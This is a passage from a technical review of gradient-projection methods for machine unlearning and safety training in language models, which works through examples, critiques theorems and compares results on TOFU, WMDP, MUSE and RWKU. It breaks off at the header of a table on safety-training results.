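Wang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate, GRU either reaches a local minimum of the forgetting loss or stops where the cosine is exactly $-1$. They suggest drawing a new batch to resume training, but, as with PCGrad, noise between batches doesn't remove the conflict. The theorem also assumes that the forgetting loss has a lower bound, which excludes gradient ascent.

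Their second theorem compares the retain loss after a corrected step with the retain loss after an uncorrected one. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the two gradients, $L$ an upper limit on the curvature of the retain loss, and $\ell$ a lower limit on its curvature along the uncorrected step. The corrected step does at least as well if

$$\ell \geq L \sin^2\phi \quad \text{and} \quad h \leq \frac{2}{L}.$$

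In a remark on this condition, Wang and colleagues treat $\sin^2\phi$ as the degree of conflict and write that gradients closer to orthogonal generally have more potential to harm retention. This is backwards, because $\sin^2\phi$ is 1 at a right angle, where the step has no first-order effect on the retain loss, and 0 at a cosine of $-1$, where the gradients point in opposite directions. Their curves show the retain loss rising as the cosine falls, and GRU does not change orthogonal gradients.

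The proof explains where the condition comes from. Under conflict, the uncorrected step's retain loss exceeds the corrected step's by at least

$$-h\,(g_f \cdot g_r) + \frac{h^2}{2}\,\|g_f\|^2\,(\ell - L\sin^2\phi).$$

The first term is the first-order damage that the correction avoids, and the second compares the effects of curvature. The proof requires each term to be non-negative. Near a right angle, the correction hardly changes the update, so an improvement is hard to guarantee, but there is also little first-order damage to avoid.

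In the worked example, $\sin^2\phi$ is 0.64, so the curvature along the step would have to be at least 64% of the upper limit on curvature in any direction, which is probably rare in a large network. Considering both terms together is more useful because the first dominates when the step is small. Even with $\ell = 0$, the correction in the example helps for any step size below $0.375/L$.

### Results on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

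Wang and colleagues report the logarithm of TOFU's forget quality, so a perfect score is zero. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B with and without GRU. The original model's utility was 0.63.

| Method | 5%: forget quality | 5%: utility | 10%: forget quality | 10%: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −16.93 → −3.52 | 0.00 → 0.52 | −14.37 → −12.19 | 0.00 → 0.31 |
| WGA | −7.75 → −5.10 | 0.44 → 0.57 | −28.57 → −19.79 | 0.12 → 0.51 |
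| NPO | −10.91 → −9.96 | 0.49 → 0.54 | −8.70 → −2.51 | 0.29 → 0.46 |
| Gradient difference | −13.48 → −12.42 | 0.55 → 0.56 | −13.92 → −11.78 | 0.39 → 0.54 |
| NPO + retain loss | −11.91 → −8.17 | 0.53 → 0.57 | −12.61 → −2.94 | 0.48 → 0.50 |

Both scores improved in every row. Gradient ascent improved greatly, but its score of −3.52 still fails TOFU's test because it is below the 0.05 threshold in both base-10 logarithms (−1.3) and natural ones (−3.0). Clipping alone left gradient ascent's utility at zero, so the projection must account for most of the improvement.

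Protecting the retain set also improves forget quality, but part of this gain is probably better retention counted a second time, because a ruined model also scores badly on forget quality. The WMDP results are consistent with this explanation, since biosecurity accuracy with gradient ascent was 24.7% both with and without GRU.

On WMDP, GRU improved retention only modestly. Zephyr-7B scored 58.1% on MMLU before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered this to 24.7%, and adding GRU raised it only to 28.5%, close to guessing. GRU raised the score from 30.3% to 37.0% with NPO, from 47.2% to 50.3% with NPO plus a retain loss, and from 41% to 44% with RMU. The RMU baseline is weak, however, because Wang and colleagues set one of its hyperparameters to 100 instead of the default 1,200 to keep training stable.

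On MUSE, the original model scored 69.4 for knowledge of the retain set. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0 without GRU and to 6.7 with it. The best combination, NPO plus a retain loss, scored 23.6 without GRU and 30.7 with it. Every method also reduced knowledge of the forget set to 0, which is more removal than the benchmark's ideal, a retrained model that scored 30.1.

The fairest comparison holds retention constant. Wang and colleagues blended each unlearned model's parameters with the original's until it recovered a chosen share of the original's utility. With Phi-1.5 on 5% TOFU at 90% of the original utility, GRU improved forget quality from −28.1 to −15.2 for gradient ascent and from −20.1 to −12.9 for NPO. The original model scored −28.8, so gradient ascent without GRU had forgotten almost nothing at that level. GRU improves the trade-off between forgetting and retention, but none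 of these blended models comes close to passing the forget-quality test.

### Doing without retain data

Wang and colleagues also propose a variant, TRU, for developers who have no retain set. For each forget example or small batch, TRU fine-tunes the original model on it and records the change in parameters, called a task vector. Subtracting this vector should remove what the model learned from the example. The remaining forget examples serve as the retain set, presumably because they contain ordinary language that the model should keep. TRU corrects each vector to avoid harming performance on those examples, scales it to length 1, and subtracts a multiple of the vectors' average from the original parameters.

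In the test of forgetting 10% of TOFU with Llama-2-7B, TRU reached a forget quality of −4.92 and a utility of 0.47. NPO without retain data reached −8.70 and 0.29, and plain task vectors reached −9.06 and 0.00. It isn't clear that the correction caused the improvement over plain task vectors. The paper's formula only lengthens a task vector, and the scaling to length 1 then undoes this. If the experiments used that formula, the improvement must come from the scaling and averaging.

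### Allowing a small rise in the retain loss

A strict ban on conflict leaves little room to forget. If the model starts near a minimum of the retain loss, almost any useful change will raise that loss a little. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, therefore permit a small rise at each step. Their update direction $d$ solves

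$$\max_d\ g_f \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_r \cdot d \geq -\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The solution is $d = g_f + \lambda_t\,g_r$ with

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(\frac{-g_f \cdot g_r - \varepsilon}{\|g_r\|^2},\ 0\right).$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives GRU's projection. In the worked example, $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $\lambda_t = 2$ and $d = (-1, 4)$. At a step size of 0.1, the retain loss then rises by 0.1 instead of staying level, and the forgetting loss falls by 1.9 instead of 1.6. The tolerance also allows an update when the gradients are exactly opposed. If $g_f$ were $(-3, 0)$, GRU would make no update, while the tolerant version would move along $(-1, 0)$. Ignoring curvature, the retain loss can rise over the whole run by at most the sum of $h_t\,\varepsilon_t$, so a developer can set a limit on the damage in advance.

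Zhou and colleagues then avoid computing two separate gradients. They start with a weight of zero on the retain loss and adjust it after each step according to what happened to that loss:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \beta\left(\frac{L_r(\theta_t) - L_r(\theta_{t+1})}{h} + \varepsilon\right).$$

They also keep the weight between zero and a fixed maximum. If the retain loss rises by more than $h\,\varepsilon$, its weight goes up for the next step; otherwise, the weight goes down. Zhou and colleagues derive this rule as an approximation to the projection. Because the rule uses the measured change in loss, it includes the effects of curvature and the optimizer, which the gradient estimate misses, but it reacts only after a damaging step.

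Zhou and colleagues compared the explicit and implicit versions of the one-sided projection on a ResNet-18 network that had to forget a class from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. Test accuracy was 91.0% with a fixed weight, 92.7% with PCGrad, 93.7% with the explicit version and 94.3% with the implicit version. A retrained network scored 94.7%. The implicit version also took about a third less time than the explicit one. They think it was more accurate because a gradually adjusted weight is more stable under noisy batches than an exact solution for each batch. The comparison includes only one result for the fixed weight, so more tuning might narrow the gap, and results from an image classifier are weak evidence about language models.

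### Comparing signs weight by weight

A dot product can be zero even when the effects in individual weights are large, because those effects can cancel. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) prevent this cancellation with a mask that updates only the weights whose forgetting and retain gradients have the same sign, so no term in the dot product is negative.

SAGO, the method of Xiao and colleagues, uses the forgetting gradient for weights where the forgetting and retain gradients have the same sign. Where the signs differ, it uses the retain gradient to help repair retained abilities instead of leaving those weights unchanged.

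Let $g_r = (1, 1)$ and $g_f = (-3, 4)$. The dot product is $+1$, which does not count as a conflict under GRU, so GRU leaves the update unchanged even though the first weight moves in a harmful direction. The table shows the first-order effects for a step size of 0.1.

| Rule | Vector | Retain loss | Forgetting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (no correction needed) | $(-3, 4)$ | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Sign mask | $(0, 4)$ | −0.4 | −1.6 |
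| SAGO | $(1, 4)$ | −0.5 | −1.3 |

The sign rules greatly reduce forgetting to prevent damage that the dot product doesn't predict, but they make the update more robust to the optimizer. If AdamW halved the step in the second weight, the uncorrected vector would become $(-3, 2)$ and raise the retain loss by 0.1. The other two vectors would still lower it, because positive rescaling can't change the sign of any weight's step. However, AdamW's momentum, which mixes in earlier gradients, can weaken this protection.

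Xiao and colleagues compared SAGO with a one-sided projection applied separately to each module of the network. The table shows both methods with two forgetting losses. For WMDP, it gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions and MMLU. For RWKU, where Llama-3-8B was trained to forget 50 public figures, it gives the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, for questions about those people and about neighbouring topics.

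| Method | WMDP | MMLU | RWKU, forget | RWKU, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| with projection | 24.5 | 53.0 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| NPO + retain loss | 30.5 | 38.2 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| with projection | 32.9 | 55.4 | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| with SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 5.4 | 41.7 |

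On WMDP, the projection brings most of the benefit, and SAGO adds about a point. On RWKU, SAGO adds 13 points in both cases, but the models still lose more than half their score on neighbouring topics. Even SAGO's best result on RWKU, with another variant of NPO, was 56.9.

The projection does much better here than in the GRU experiments. When Xiao and colleagues projected across the whole network at once, as GRU does, gradient difference reached 51.0% on MMLU, compared with 30.0% in Wang and colleagues' paper. One likely reason is that they add the retain gradient back after the projection. In the original worked example, their step uses $(1, 4)$, which lowers the retain loss, while GRU's $(0, 4)$ leaves it unchanged. Xiao and colleagues also trained for 100 steps instead of 20, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

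Their direct comparison with GRU needs some caution too. It uses an MMLU score of 42.1% for GRU with NPO plus a retain loss, but Wang and colleagues report 50.3% for that combination, with almost the same biosecurity accuracy. Using the higher figure, SAGO's lead with gradient difference shrinks from 12 points to about 4.

Xiao and colleagues also claim that, with equal weights on the two gradients, SAGO's update is always better aligned with the retain gradient than the projection's. The claim fails when the two gradients have the same sign in every coordinate. If $g_r = (1, 1)$ and $g_f = (7, 1)$, SAGO drops the retain gradient and uses $(7, 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.80 with $g_r$. The projection removes nothing because the gradients don't conflict, so its update is the sum $(8, 2)$, with a cosine of 0.86. In their measurements, SAGO was slightly better aligned on average.

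### Looking one retain step ahead

The methods so far correct the update at the model's current parameters. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, try to steer training towards parameters where the gradients conflict less. They take a trial step of size $\alpha$ that lowers the retain loss, measure the forgetting loss at the new point, and minimise

$$L_r(\theta) + L_f\big(\theta - \alpha\,g_r(\theta)\big).$$

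The first-order expansion shows why this could help:

$$L_f(\theta - \alpha\,g_r) \approx L_f(\theta) - \alpha\,(g_f \cdot g_r).$$

Minimising the left side therefore rewards a larger dot product. The objective favours forgetting that persists after a later training step on the retain data. But training can also increase a positive dot product by making the gradients longer, without reducing the angle between them.

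Patel and Qiu report that the look-ahead kept the cosine higher during unlearning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though they measured the cosine in only one layer. Their main score is the average gap to a retrained model over four measures, two of which concern forgetting. The table compares training with and without the look-ahead for a ResNet-18 unlearning random images.

| Task | Average gap, without → with | Test accuracy, without → with | Test accuracy, retrained |
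|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 3.15 → 0.89 | 93.74 → 92.95 | 94.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 3.51 → 2.62 | 88.99 → 90.23 | 91.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 4.28 → 3.96 | 73.11 → 73.02 | 74.69 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 15.64 → 8.07 | 70.01 → 63.02 | 67.27 |

The average gap shrank in all four tasks, but test accuracy improved in only one and fell by 7 points in the last. The gap still shrank in that last task because the network's error rate on the forget set rose from 16.0% to 32.7%, almost exactly the retrained network's 32.8%. The look-ahead made these networks behave more like retrained ones, but the results don't show that a higher cosine reduced side effects.

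### When the test is also the constraint

GRU's formula guarantees that the cosine after correction is zero at every step where the gradients conflicted, whatever happens to the model. Gradient ascent with GRU met the constraint throughout its WMDP run and still finished at 28.5% on MMLU. When a method forces the cosine to be non-negative, developers can use the corrected value to check that the code works, but not as evidence of safety.

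The guarantee is also only a first-order estimate on a retain set, so it is reliable only for small updates and may not extend to data outside that set. It applies to the averaged retain gradient instead of the current one.

The cosine before the correction does vary between runs, but it doesn't rank methods by their side effects. Xiao and colleagues averaged several cosines over 100 training steps on WMDP's cybersecurity task:

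| Method | Forgetting vs. retain gradient | Final update vs. retain gradient | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −0.40 | 0.42 | 55.6 |
| Projection | −0.52 | 0.52 | 58.5 |
| SAGO | −0.35 | 0.57 | 59.7 |

The projection kept more ability than plain gradient difference, even though its raw gradients conflicted the most. The raw cosine measures how much the correction has to remove at each step, not how much damage the corrected update still does. The cosine of the final update ranks the methods correctly, but there are only three, and two were designed to raise that cosine. Gradient difference also had a clearly positive final cosine, which predicts a falling retain loss, yet its MMLU score fell by about 4 points from the original 59.8.

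A developer can again test for side effects by computing a second retain gradient on examples that the correction never uses, preferably ones close in subject to the forget set. In the original worked example, GRU's corrected vector is $(0, 4)$. If the gradient on the held-out set is $(1, -0.5)$, their dot product is $-2$, and a step of 0.1 should raise the held-out loss by 0.2, even though the constraint implies no damage. Measuring the held-out loss before and after a step takes even less compute, since it needs no extra gradient, and it includes the effects of curvature and the optimizer. This detects damage only after the step, but a developer who has saved the earlier parameters can undo the step.

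## Protecting many retained directions at once

GRU compares the forgetting gradient with one averaged retain gradient. An average can hide damage because effects on different examples can cancel. Suppose two retained examples have the gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, the retain gradient of the worked example. With $g_f = (-3, 4)$, GRU's correction gives $(0, 4)$, and a step of 0.1 leaves the average retain loss unchanged to first order. But the loss falls by 0.4 on the first example and rises by 0.4 on the second.

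Protecting both examples requires a separate constraint for each, just as GEM uses one constraint per task. The closest vector to $g_f$ that raises neither loss is $(0.5, 0.5)$. A step along it reduces the forgetting loss by only 0.05, compared with 1.6 for a step along GRU's vector.

### The equivalence theorem

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, apply this idea to language models. They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues of the previous section, and they first posted the paper in November 2025. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on retained example $i$. The retain-gradient subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding these gradients:

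$$T_r = \text{span}\{g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n\}.$$

Their central claim is that an update leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order if and only if the update is orthogonal to $T_r$. Such an update can still change the loss through curvature.

If the update is orthogonal to $T_r$, it is orthogonal to every sum of retain gradients, so the loss on any group of retained examples does not change. Conversely, if the loss does not change on any group, it does not change on any single example, since one example is also a group. The update is then orthogonal to each $g_i$, and therefore to every linear combination of them.

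The second half of the claim holds only if the loss stays level on every example separately. The claim would be false if "retain loss" meant only the average, because the vector $(0, 4)$ keeps the average level in the example above but isn't orthogonal to $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$. The formal version in the paper's appendix includes this requirement, but the abstract omits it.

Orthogonality is also stricter than GEM's condition, because it forbids improvements as well as damage. The two example gradients span the whole plane, so the only update orthogonal to both is zero.

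### What "orthogonal" means under Adam

Because Adam rescales each parameter's step, a gradient that is orthogonal to the retain gradient can produce a step that isn't. For example, suppose $g_r = (1, 1)$ and the projected gradient is $(-1, 1)$. If Adam halves the step in the second parameter, the parameters move in the direction $(1, -0.5)$. The dot product of this direction with $g_r$ is $0.5$, so the retain loss rises.

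Zhou and colleagues deal with this by putting a weight on each parameter in the dot product:

$$\langle u, v \rangle_H = \sum_j H_j\,u_j\,v_j.$$

If the weights are Adam's scaling factors, here 1 and 0.5, then $(-1, 2)$ counts as orthogonal to $(1, 1)$. Adam rescales it to $(-1, 1)$, which leaves the retain loss unchanged.

However, the paper uses Adam's scaling factors as the weights in one ablation but their squares in its description of the algorithm. With squared weights of 1 and 0.25, $(-1, 4)$ counts as orthogonal to $g_r$. Adam rescales it to $(-1, 2)$, whose dot product with $g_r$ is 1 rather than 0. Only the unsquared factors give the promised guarantee, and even they don't account for Adam's momentum. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, point out that with an optimizer like Adam, the projection has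 to act on the final step instead of the raw gradient.

The choice between plain and Adam-weighted orthogonality made a modest difference in practice. With Llama-3.2-3B, the plain version gave a forget score of 0.21 (lower is better) and a retain score of 0.76, while the Adam-weighted version gave 0.17 and 0.78.

### From the theorem to the algorithm

The method, GU, fits around an existing unlearning loss. At each training step it does the following:

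1. It computes the gradient of the combined loss and a separate retain gradient on a small batch.
2. Every few steps, it adds the rescaled retain gradient to a stored set of directions, but only if the gradient contains enough that the set doesn't already cover.
3. It subtracts the retain part from the combined gradient to recover $g_f$, then removes the components of $g_f$ along the stored directions.
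4. It adds the retain gradient back, undoes the rescaling and passes the result to the optimizer.

This procedure adds little compute. On Llama-3.2-1B, a run took 226 seconds without GU and 229 to 233 seconds with it, and peak memory rose by less than 5%.

GU is more efficient because it departs from the theorem. Each stored direction is a batch gradient, so effects on examples within a batch can still cancel, which was the original problem. GU also takes its retain gradient from the KL divergence to the original model. This gradient is zero until the model changes, so at first there is no direction to protect. GU applies the projection only to the last few blocks, the final normalisation and the output layer. Wang and colleagues found that gradient ascent did the most damage in the shallow layers. If training also updates those layers, GU would not correct their updates.

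An optional rule in the paper appears to contain a sign error. It keeps components of $g_f$ along stored directions where the forgetting and retain gradients have opposite signs. These components raise the retain loss, but the paper keeps them on the grounds that they lower it. In the original worked example, the rule would keep the harmful $-3$ component, capped at $-2$, and a step of 0.1 would raise the retain loss by 0.2. If the experiments used the rule as written, GU did not remove all of the conflict.

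### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning methods on TOFU, with three model sizes and three forget set sizes, for a total of 72 comparisons. They scored both forgetting and retention by extraction strength, which is one minus the share of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. It should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. The table shows four of the methods on Llama-3.2-3B with a forget set covering 10% of the authors. SimNPO is a version of NPO without a reference model, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions with adjusted logits.

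| Method | Forget set, without → with GU | Retain set, without → with GU | Model utility, without → with GU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.60 |
| NPO | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.64 → 0.65 |
| UNDIAL | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.35 → 0.79 | 0.66 → 0.70 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.89 on the forget set and 0.87 on the retain set. GU improved the retain score in 66 of the 72 comparisons and model utility in 62. Forgetting improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and got worse in 21.

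GU consistently helps retention, but projection may not be the only reason. On Llama-3.2-1B, UNDIAL with GU reached a retain score of 0.69, up from 0.65 before unlearning. An update that only avoids changing the retain loss wouldn't be expected to raise the score, so the retain gradient that GU adds back probably contributed.

On the MUSE novels, GU improved SimNPO's forget score from 0.14 to 0.08 and raised ROUGE on the retain set from 0.51 to 0.60. On the news articles, it lowered the forget score from 0.18 to 0.10 but barely changed retention. It did not help gradient difference on the novels, where retention was zero with and without it.

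The WMDP cybersecurity results are weaker. With SimNPO, GU barely changed Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous questions, from 41.92% to 41.77%, both close to the original model's 44.5%. With WGA, GU raised MMLU accuracy from 25.5% to 55.0%, but largely by preserving much of the knowledge that the model was supposed to lose, since accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose from 24.6% to 38.2%.

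In the overhead measurements, SimNPO on Llama-3.2-1B had a forget score of 0.12 and a utility of 0.59 with one direction stored for each set of weights, and 0.12 and 0.60 with 32 stored. If one direction does about as well as 32, these experiments provide little evidence about the value of protecting many.

### Projecting against each example

OrthoGrad, from *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the theorem. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the retain batch, uses a QR decomposition to turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, and subtracts the components of the forgetting gradient along all of them.

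They also tested the averaged version on Whisper-Tiny, a small speech-recognition model. The goal was to make the model stop transcribing one speaker correctly while still transcribing everyone else. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of word error rates over five choices of speaker. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Projection against | Other people's speech (lower is better) | New recordings of the forgotten speaker (higher is better) |
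|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 29.4 ± 14.1 | 64.3 ± 35.5 |
| Each example | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 7.0 |
| Average gradient, LoRA | 41.2 ± 25.7 | 63.3 ± 35.4 |
| Each example, LoRA | 16.4 ± 0.3 | 81.2 ± 24.0 |

The original model's error rate on other people's speech was 11.1%. Without LoRA, the two projections caused similar damage on average, but the averaged projection did well with some speakers and badly with others, as expected if cancellation depends on which examples are in the batch. With LoRA, the per-example projection was also much better on average. I find this the best direct evidence that averaging matters, though it comes from five speakers and a small speech model.

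Storing a separate gradient for each retained example takes too much memory to scale easily. Each gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so a batch of 32 examples would need about 450 gigabytes. Zhou and colleagues left OrthoGrad out of their comparison partly for this reason, so their results don't show whether GU loses much protection by using batch gradients. With LoRA, however, the gradients cover only the added matrices. This cut the number of trainable parameters from 86 million to 884,000 in an image model that Shamsian and colleagues profiled, so a comparison on language models may be feasible.

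### How much forgetting survives

Each protected direction takes something away from the forgetting update. If the protected directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the share of first-order forgetting that survives is

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2(g_f, u_i).$$

Protecting another direction never increases the share of forgetting that is kept. With a third parameter, the worked example could have $g_f = (-3, 4, 2)$ and retain gradients $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$. Projecting against the average retain gradient leaves $(0, 4, 2)$, which keeps 69% of the forgetting. Projecting against both retain gradients leaves $(0, 0, 2)$, which keeps 14%.

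Protecting many directions can remove much of the forgetting even when most dimensions remain free. In a model with a billion parameters and 4,000 protected examples, more than 999 million dimensions are still free, and a random forgetting gradient would lose almost nothing. But actual forgetting gradients overlap with retain gradients because both come from text that the same model processes in similar ways. Protecting ten perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of $-0.3$ with $g_f$ would remove 90% of the forgetting, although protecting any one of them would remove only 9%.

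Zhou and colleagues deny that projection weakens forgetting, because the projected step still lowers the forgetting loss unless $g_f$ lies entirely in the protected subspace. This argument shows only that projection doesn't stop forgetting completely. Their experiments are better evidence, since forgetting held up or improved in most of the TOFU comparisons. Adam may partly explain this result. It adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, so a gradient that stays shorter after projection doesn't necessarily produce shorter steps.

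### Repeated removal requests

A developer who receives removal requests over months or years may have to protect more directions with each request. Belieni and colleagues studied this problem with a method called COP. Unlike GU, COP protects the earlier forget sets, so that a later update neither brings back what the model has forgotten nor pushes the model further in the same direction.

COP stores activations instead of gradients. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so a change $\Delta W$ has no effect on that input if $\Delta W x = 0$. COP keeps a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $V$, that covers most of the variation in the layer's inputs on earlier forget sets. It then projects each new gradient $G$:

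$$\tilde G = G\,(I - VV^\top).$$

The set of protected directions grows with every request. A layer with $d$ inputs and $r$ protected directions can change its response in only $d - r$ directions, so it can't change once $r$ reaches $d$. Belieni and colleagues allowed up to 256 new directions per request. At that rate, eight requests could leave a layer with 2,048 inputs unable to change. A lower cap postpones this but protects earlier requests less well. The update can also vanish before $r$ reaches $d$ if the protected directions already cover the inputs that the new forget set produces.

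They tested five unlearning requests in a row on TOFU, each to forget two authors. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B after the last request. Memorization is the share of answer tokens across all five forget sets that the model still predicts correctly.

| Method | Model utility, without → with COP | Memorization, without → with COP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.16 → 0.46 | 0.30 → 0.63 |
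| NPO | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| Training on refusals | 0.04 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.59 |

The original model had a utility of 0.60 and a memorization score of 0.97. COP prevented two collapses, but memorization was also higher with COP in three of the four rows. The comparison is hard to interpret for gradient difference and refusal training, because a collapsed model predicts few tokens correctly whether or not it has forgotten anything.

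Raising the cap from 16 to 256 directions improved utility and hardly affected extraction strength on the forget sets. The loss of capacity follows from the mathematics, but it didn't noticeably weaken forgetting over five requests. Five requests may be too few to reveal the effect, and the experiment used one random seed and models of at most 3 billion parameters.

Accumulating retained directions would raise a further problem, since a later unlearning request may concern something the developer has been protecting. Feng, Tu and colleagues (2025) face this problem in *FG-OrIU*, where image classifiers have to forget one group of classes after another. They keep one subspace for forgotten classes and one for remaining classes. After each request, they expand the first and shrink the second by removing features that overlap with the newly forgotten classes.

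### What the retain sample leaves out

These guarantees apply only to the examples whose gradients or activations went into the projection. Closely related knowledge that the sample leaves out can still be damaged. This can happen in a linear classifier, where the score for an input $x$ is $\theta \cdot x$ and the gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of that example's input.

Suppose $\theta = (2, 0)$, the retained input is $(1, 0)$ and the forget input is $(1, 1)$. Their scores, which are their dot products with $\theta$, are both 2. To bring the forget input's score to 0 without changing the retained one, unlearning moves the parameters to $(2, -2)$. The change, $(0, -2)$, is orthogonal to the retain gradient, but the score of an unseen neighbour at $(1, 0.5)$ still drops from 2 to 1.

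Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that when a classifier unlearns by training on random labels, fine-tuning it on the entire retain set can restore a retrained model's predictions on every retained example but still leave wrong predictions on unseen inputs near the forget set. For gradient ascent on a single example in linear regression, they show that the extra loss on another example grows with the square of the overlap between the two inputs. When a digit classifier unlearned the nines, the digits whose representations were closest to nine lost the most accuracy relative to a retrained model.

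Language models show the same pattern. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's representations lost the most ROUGE. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites evidence that general benchmarks such as MMLU and TruthfulQA miss some of this damage. The method in *RA$^2$* (2026) relies on retained reference points called anchors. Cutting their number from 5,000 to 512 lowered a score for knowledge close to the forget set from 41.8 to 37.0, but lowered MMLU by only about one point.

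A proxy retain set can even be misleading, because accuracy on it can rise while accuracy on the original task falls. Shamsian and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object as the retain set. After they used OrthoGrad to unlearn a random set of training images, accuracy on the retain pictures rose from 49% to 62%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 82% to 68%. The forgetting itself may have caused some of that fall.

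Collecting more text of the same general kind may not help much. *RA$^2$* compared 500 Wikipedia passages with 25 of them, holding the number of training presentations constant. MMLU was 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25, and the score for neighbouring knowledge was higher with 25. Choosing examples closer to the forget set seems more useful, although the measured gain is small. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), gradient difference gave a neighbour score of 0.584 with a retain set of neighbouring facts, compared with 0.564 with generic Wikipedia text. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes keeping the whole retain set but sampling the examples nearest the forget set more often.

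Projection might avoid the relearning that Li and colleagues saw when they trained on retain text close to the forget set, because it can protect an example without training on it. But protecting the examples most at risk also limits forgetting the most, since their gradients overlap most with the forgetting gradient. In the linear example, adding the neighbour $(1, 0.5)$ to the protected set leaves no direction to move in, so the model can't forget.

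Dolgova and Stich change the forgetting target instead. They train a small classifier on retained neighbours of the forget set and label the forget examples with its predictions rather than random ones. If a model retrained without the forget set would also have given the forget input a score of 2, there is no reason to push that score to 0, and the neighbour keeps its score. This suits a developer who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data. It helps less with hazardous knowledge, because a model that can still work out the answer from neighbouring facts hasn't forgotten enough.

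## When safety training lowers general ability

Safety training can lower a model's performance on tasks that have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call this cost the alignment tax, or the safety tax. It is the score on a general benchmark before safety training minus the score afterwards:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the benchmark score. A positive value means that the model lost ability.

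The measured loss of ability depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through two stages of safety training. The model lost 1.4 points on MMLU but 12.4 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. Its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so these figures measure only the loss from further training.

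Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss. There is less reason to expect $g_s$ to conflict strongly with the retain gradient $g_r$ than there is for an unlearning gradient, because safety training teaches new answers to a limited set of requests, while unlearning by gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on text.

### Projecting the safety update

Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat safety training as continual learning, with general abilities as the earlier tasks and safety as the new one. They don't claim that gradient interference explains all of the loss in general ability, and poor data and badly calibrated refusals can also contribute.

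Their method, OGPSA, needs a stand-in for general ability because most benchmark scores have no usable gradient. It uses reference losses on two small datasets, with 200 examples of helpful answers from UltraFeedback and 200 of truthful answers from HaluEval. For preference training, each example also has a rejected answer. The method then works as follows:

1. Every few steps, it computes one gradient for each reference set, $g_1$ and $g_2$.
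2. It scales $g_1$ to length 1, which gives the first protected direction, $u_1$.
3. It removes from $g_2$ the component along $u_1$ and scales the remainder to length 1, which gives $u_2$. If almost nothing remains, it drops this direction.
4. It removes both directions from every safety gradient until the next refresh:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - (g_s \cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g_s \cdot u_2)\,u_2.$$

Unlike GRU, OGPSA projects even when the gradients agree. Suppose $g_r = (1, 0)$ is the only reference gradient and $g_s = (3, 4)$ is the safety gradient. A plain gradient step with learning rate 0.1 lowers the general loss by 0.3 and the safety loss by 2.5, so nothing needs correcting. OGPSA still projects $g_s$ to $(0, 4)$, which loses the improvement in general ability and 36% of the progress on safety.

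Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 requests from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, paired with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), and SFT followed by DPO. The table shows scores without and with OGPSA. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, WildChat measures refusals of toxic requests from real conversations, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

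| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
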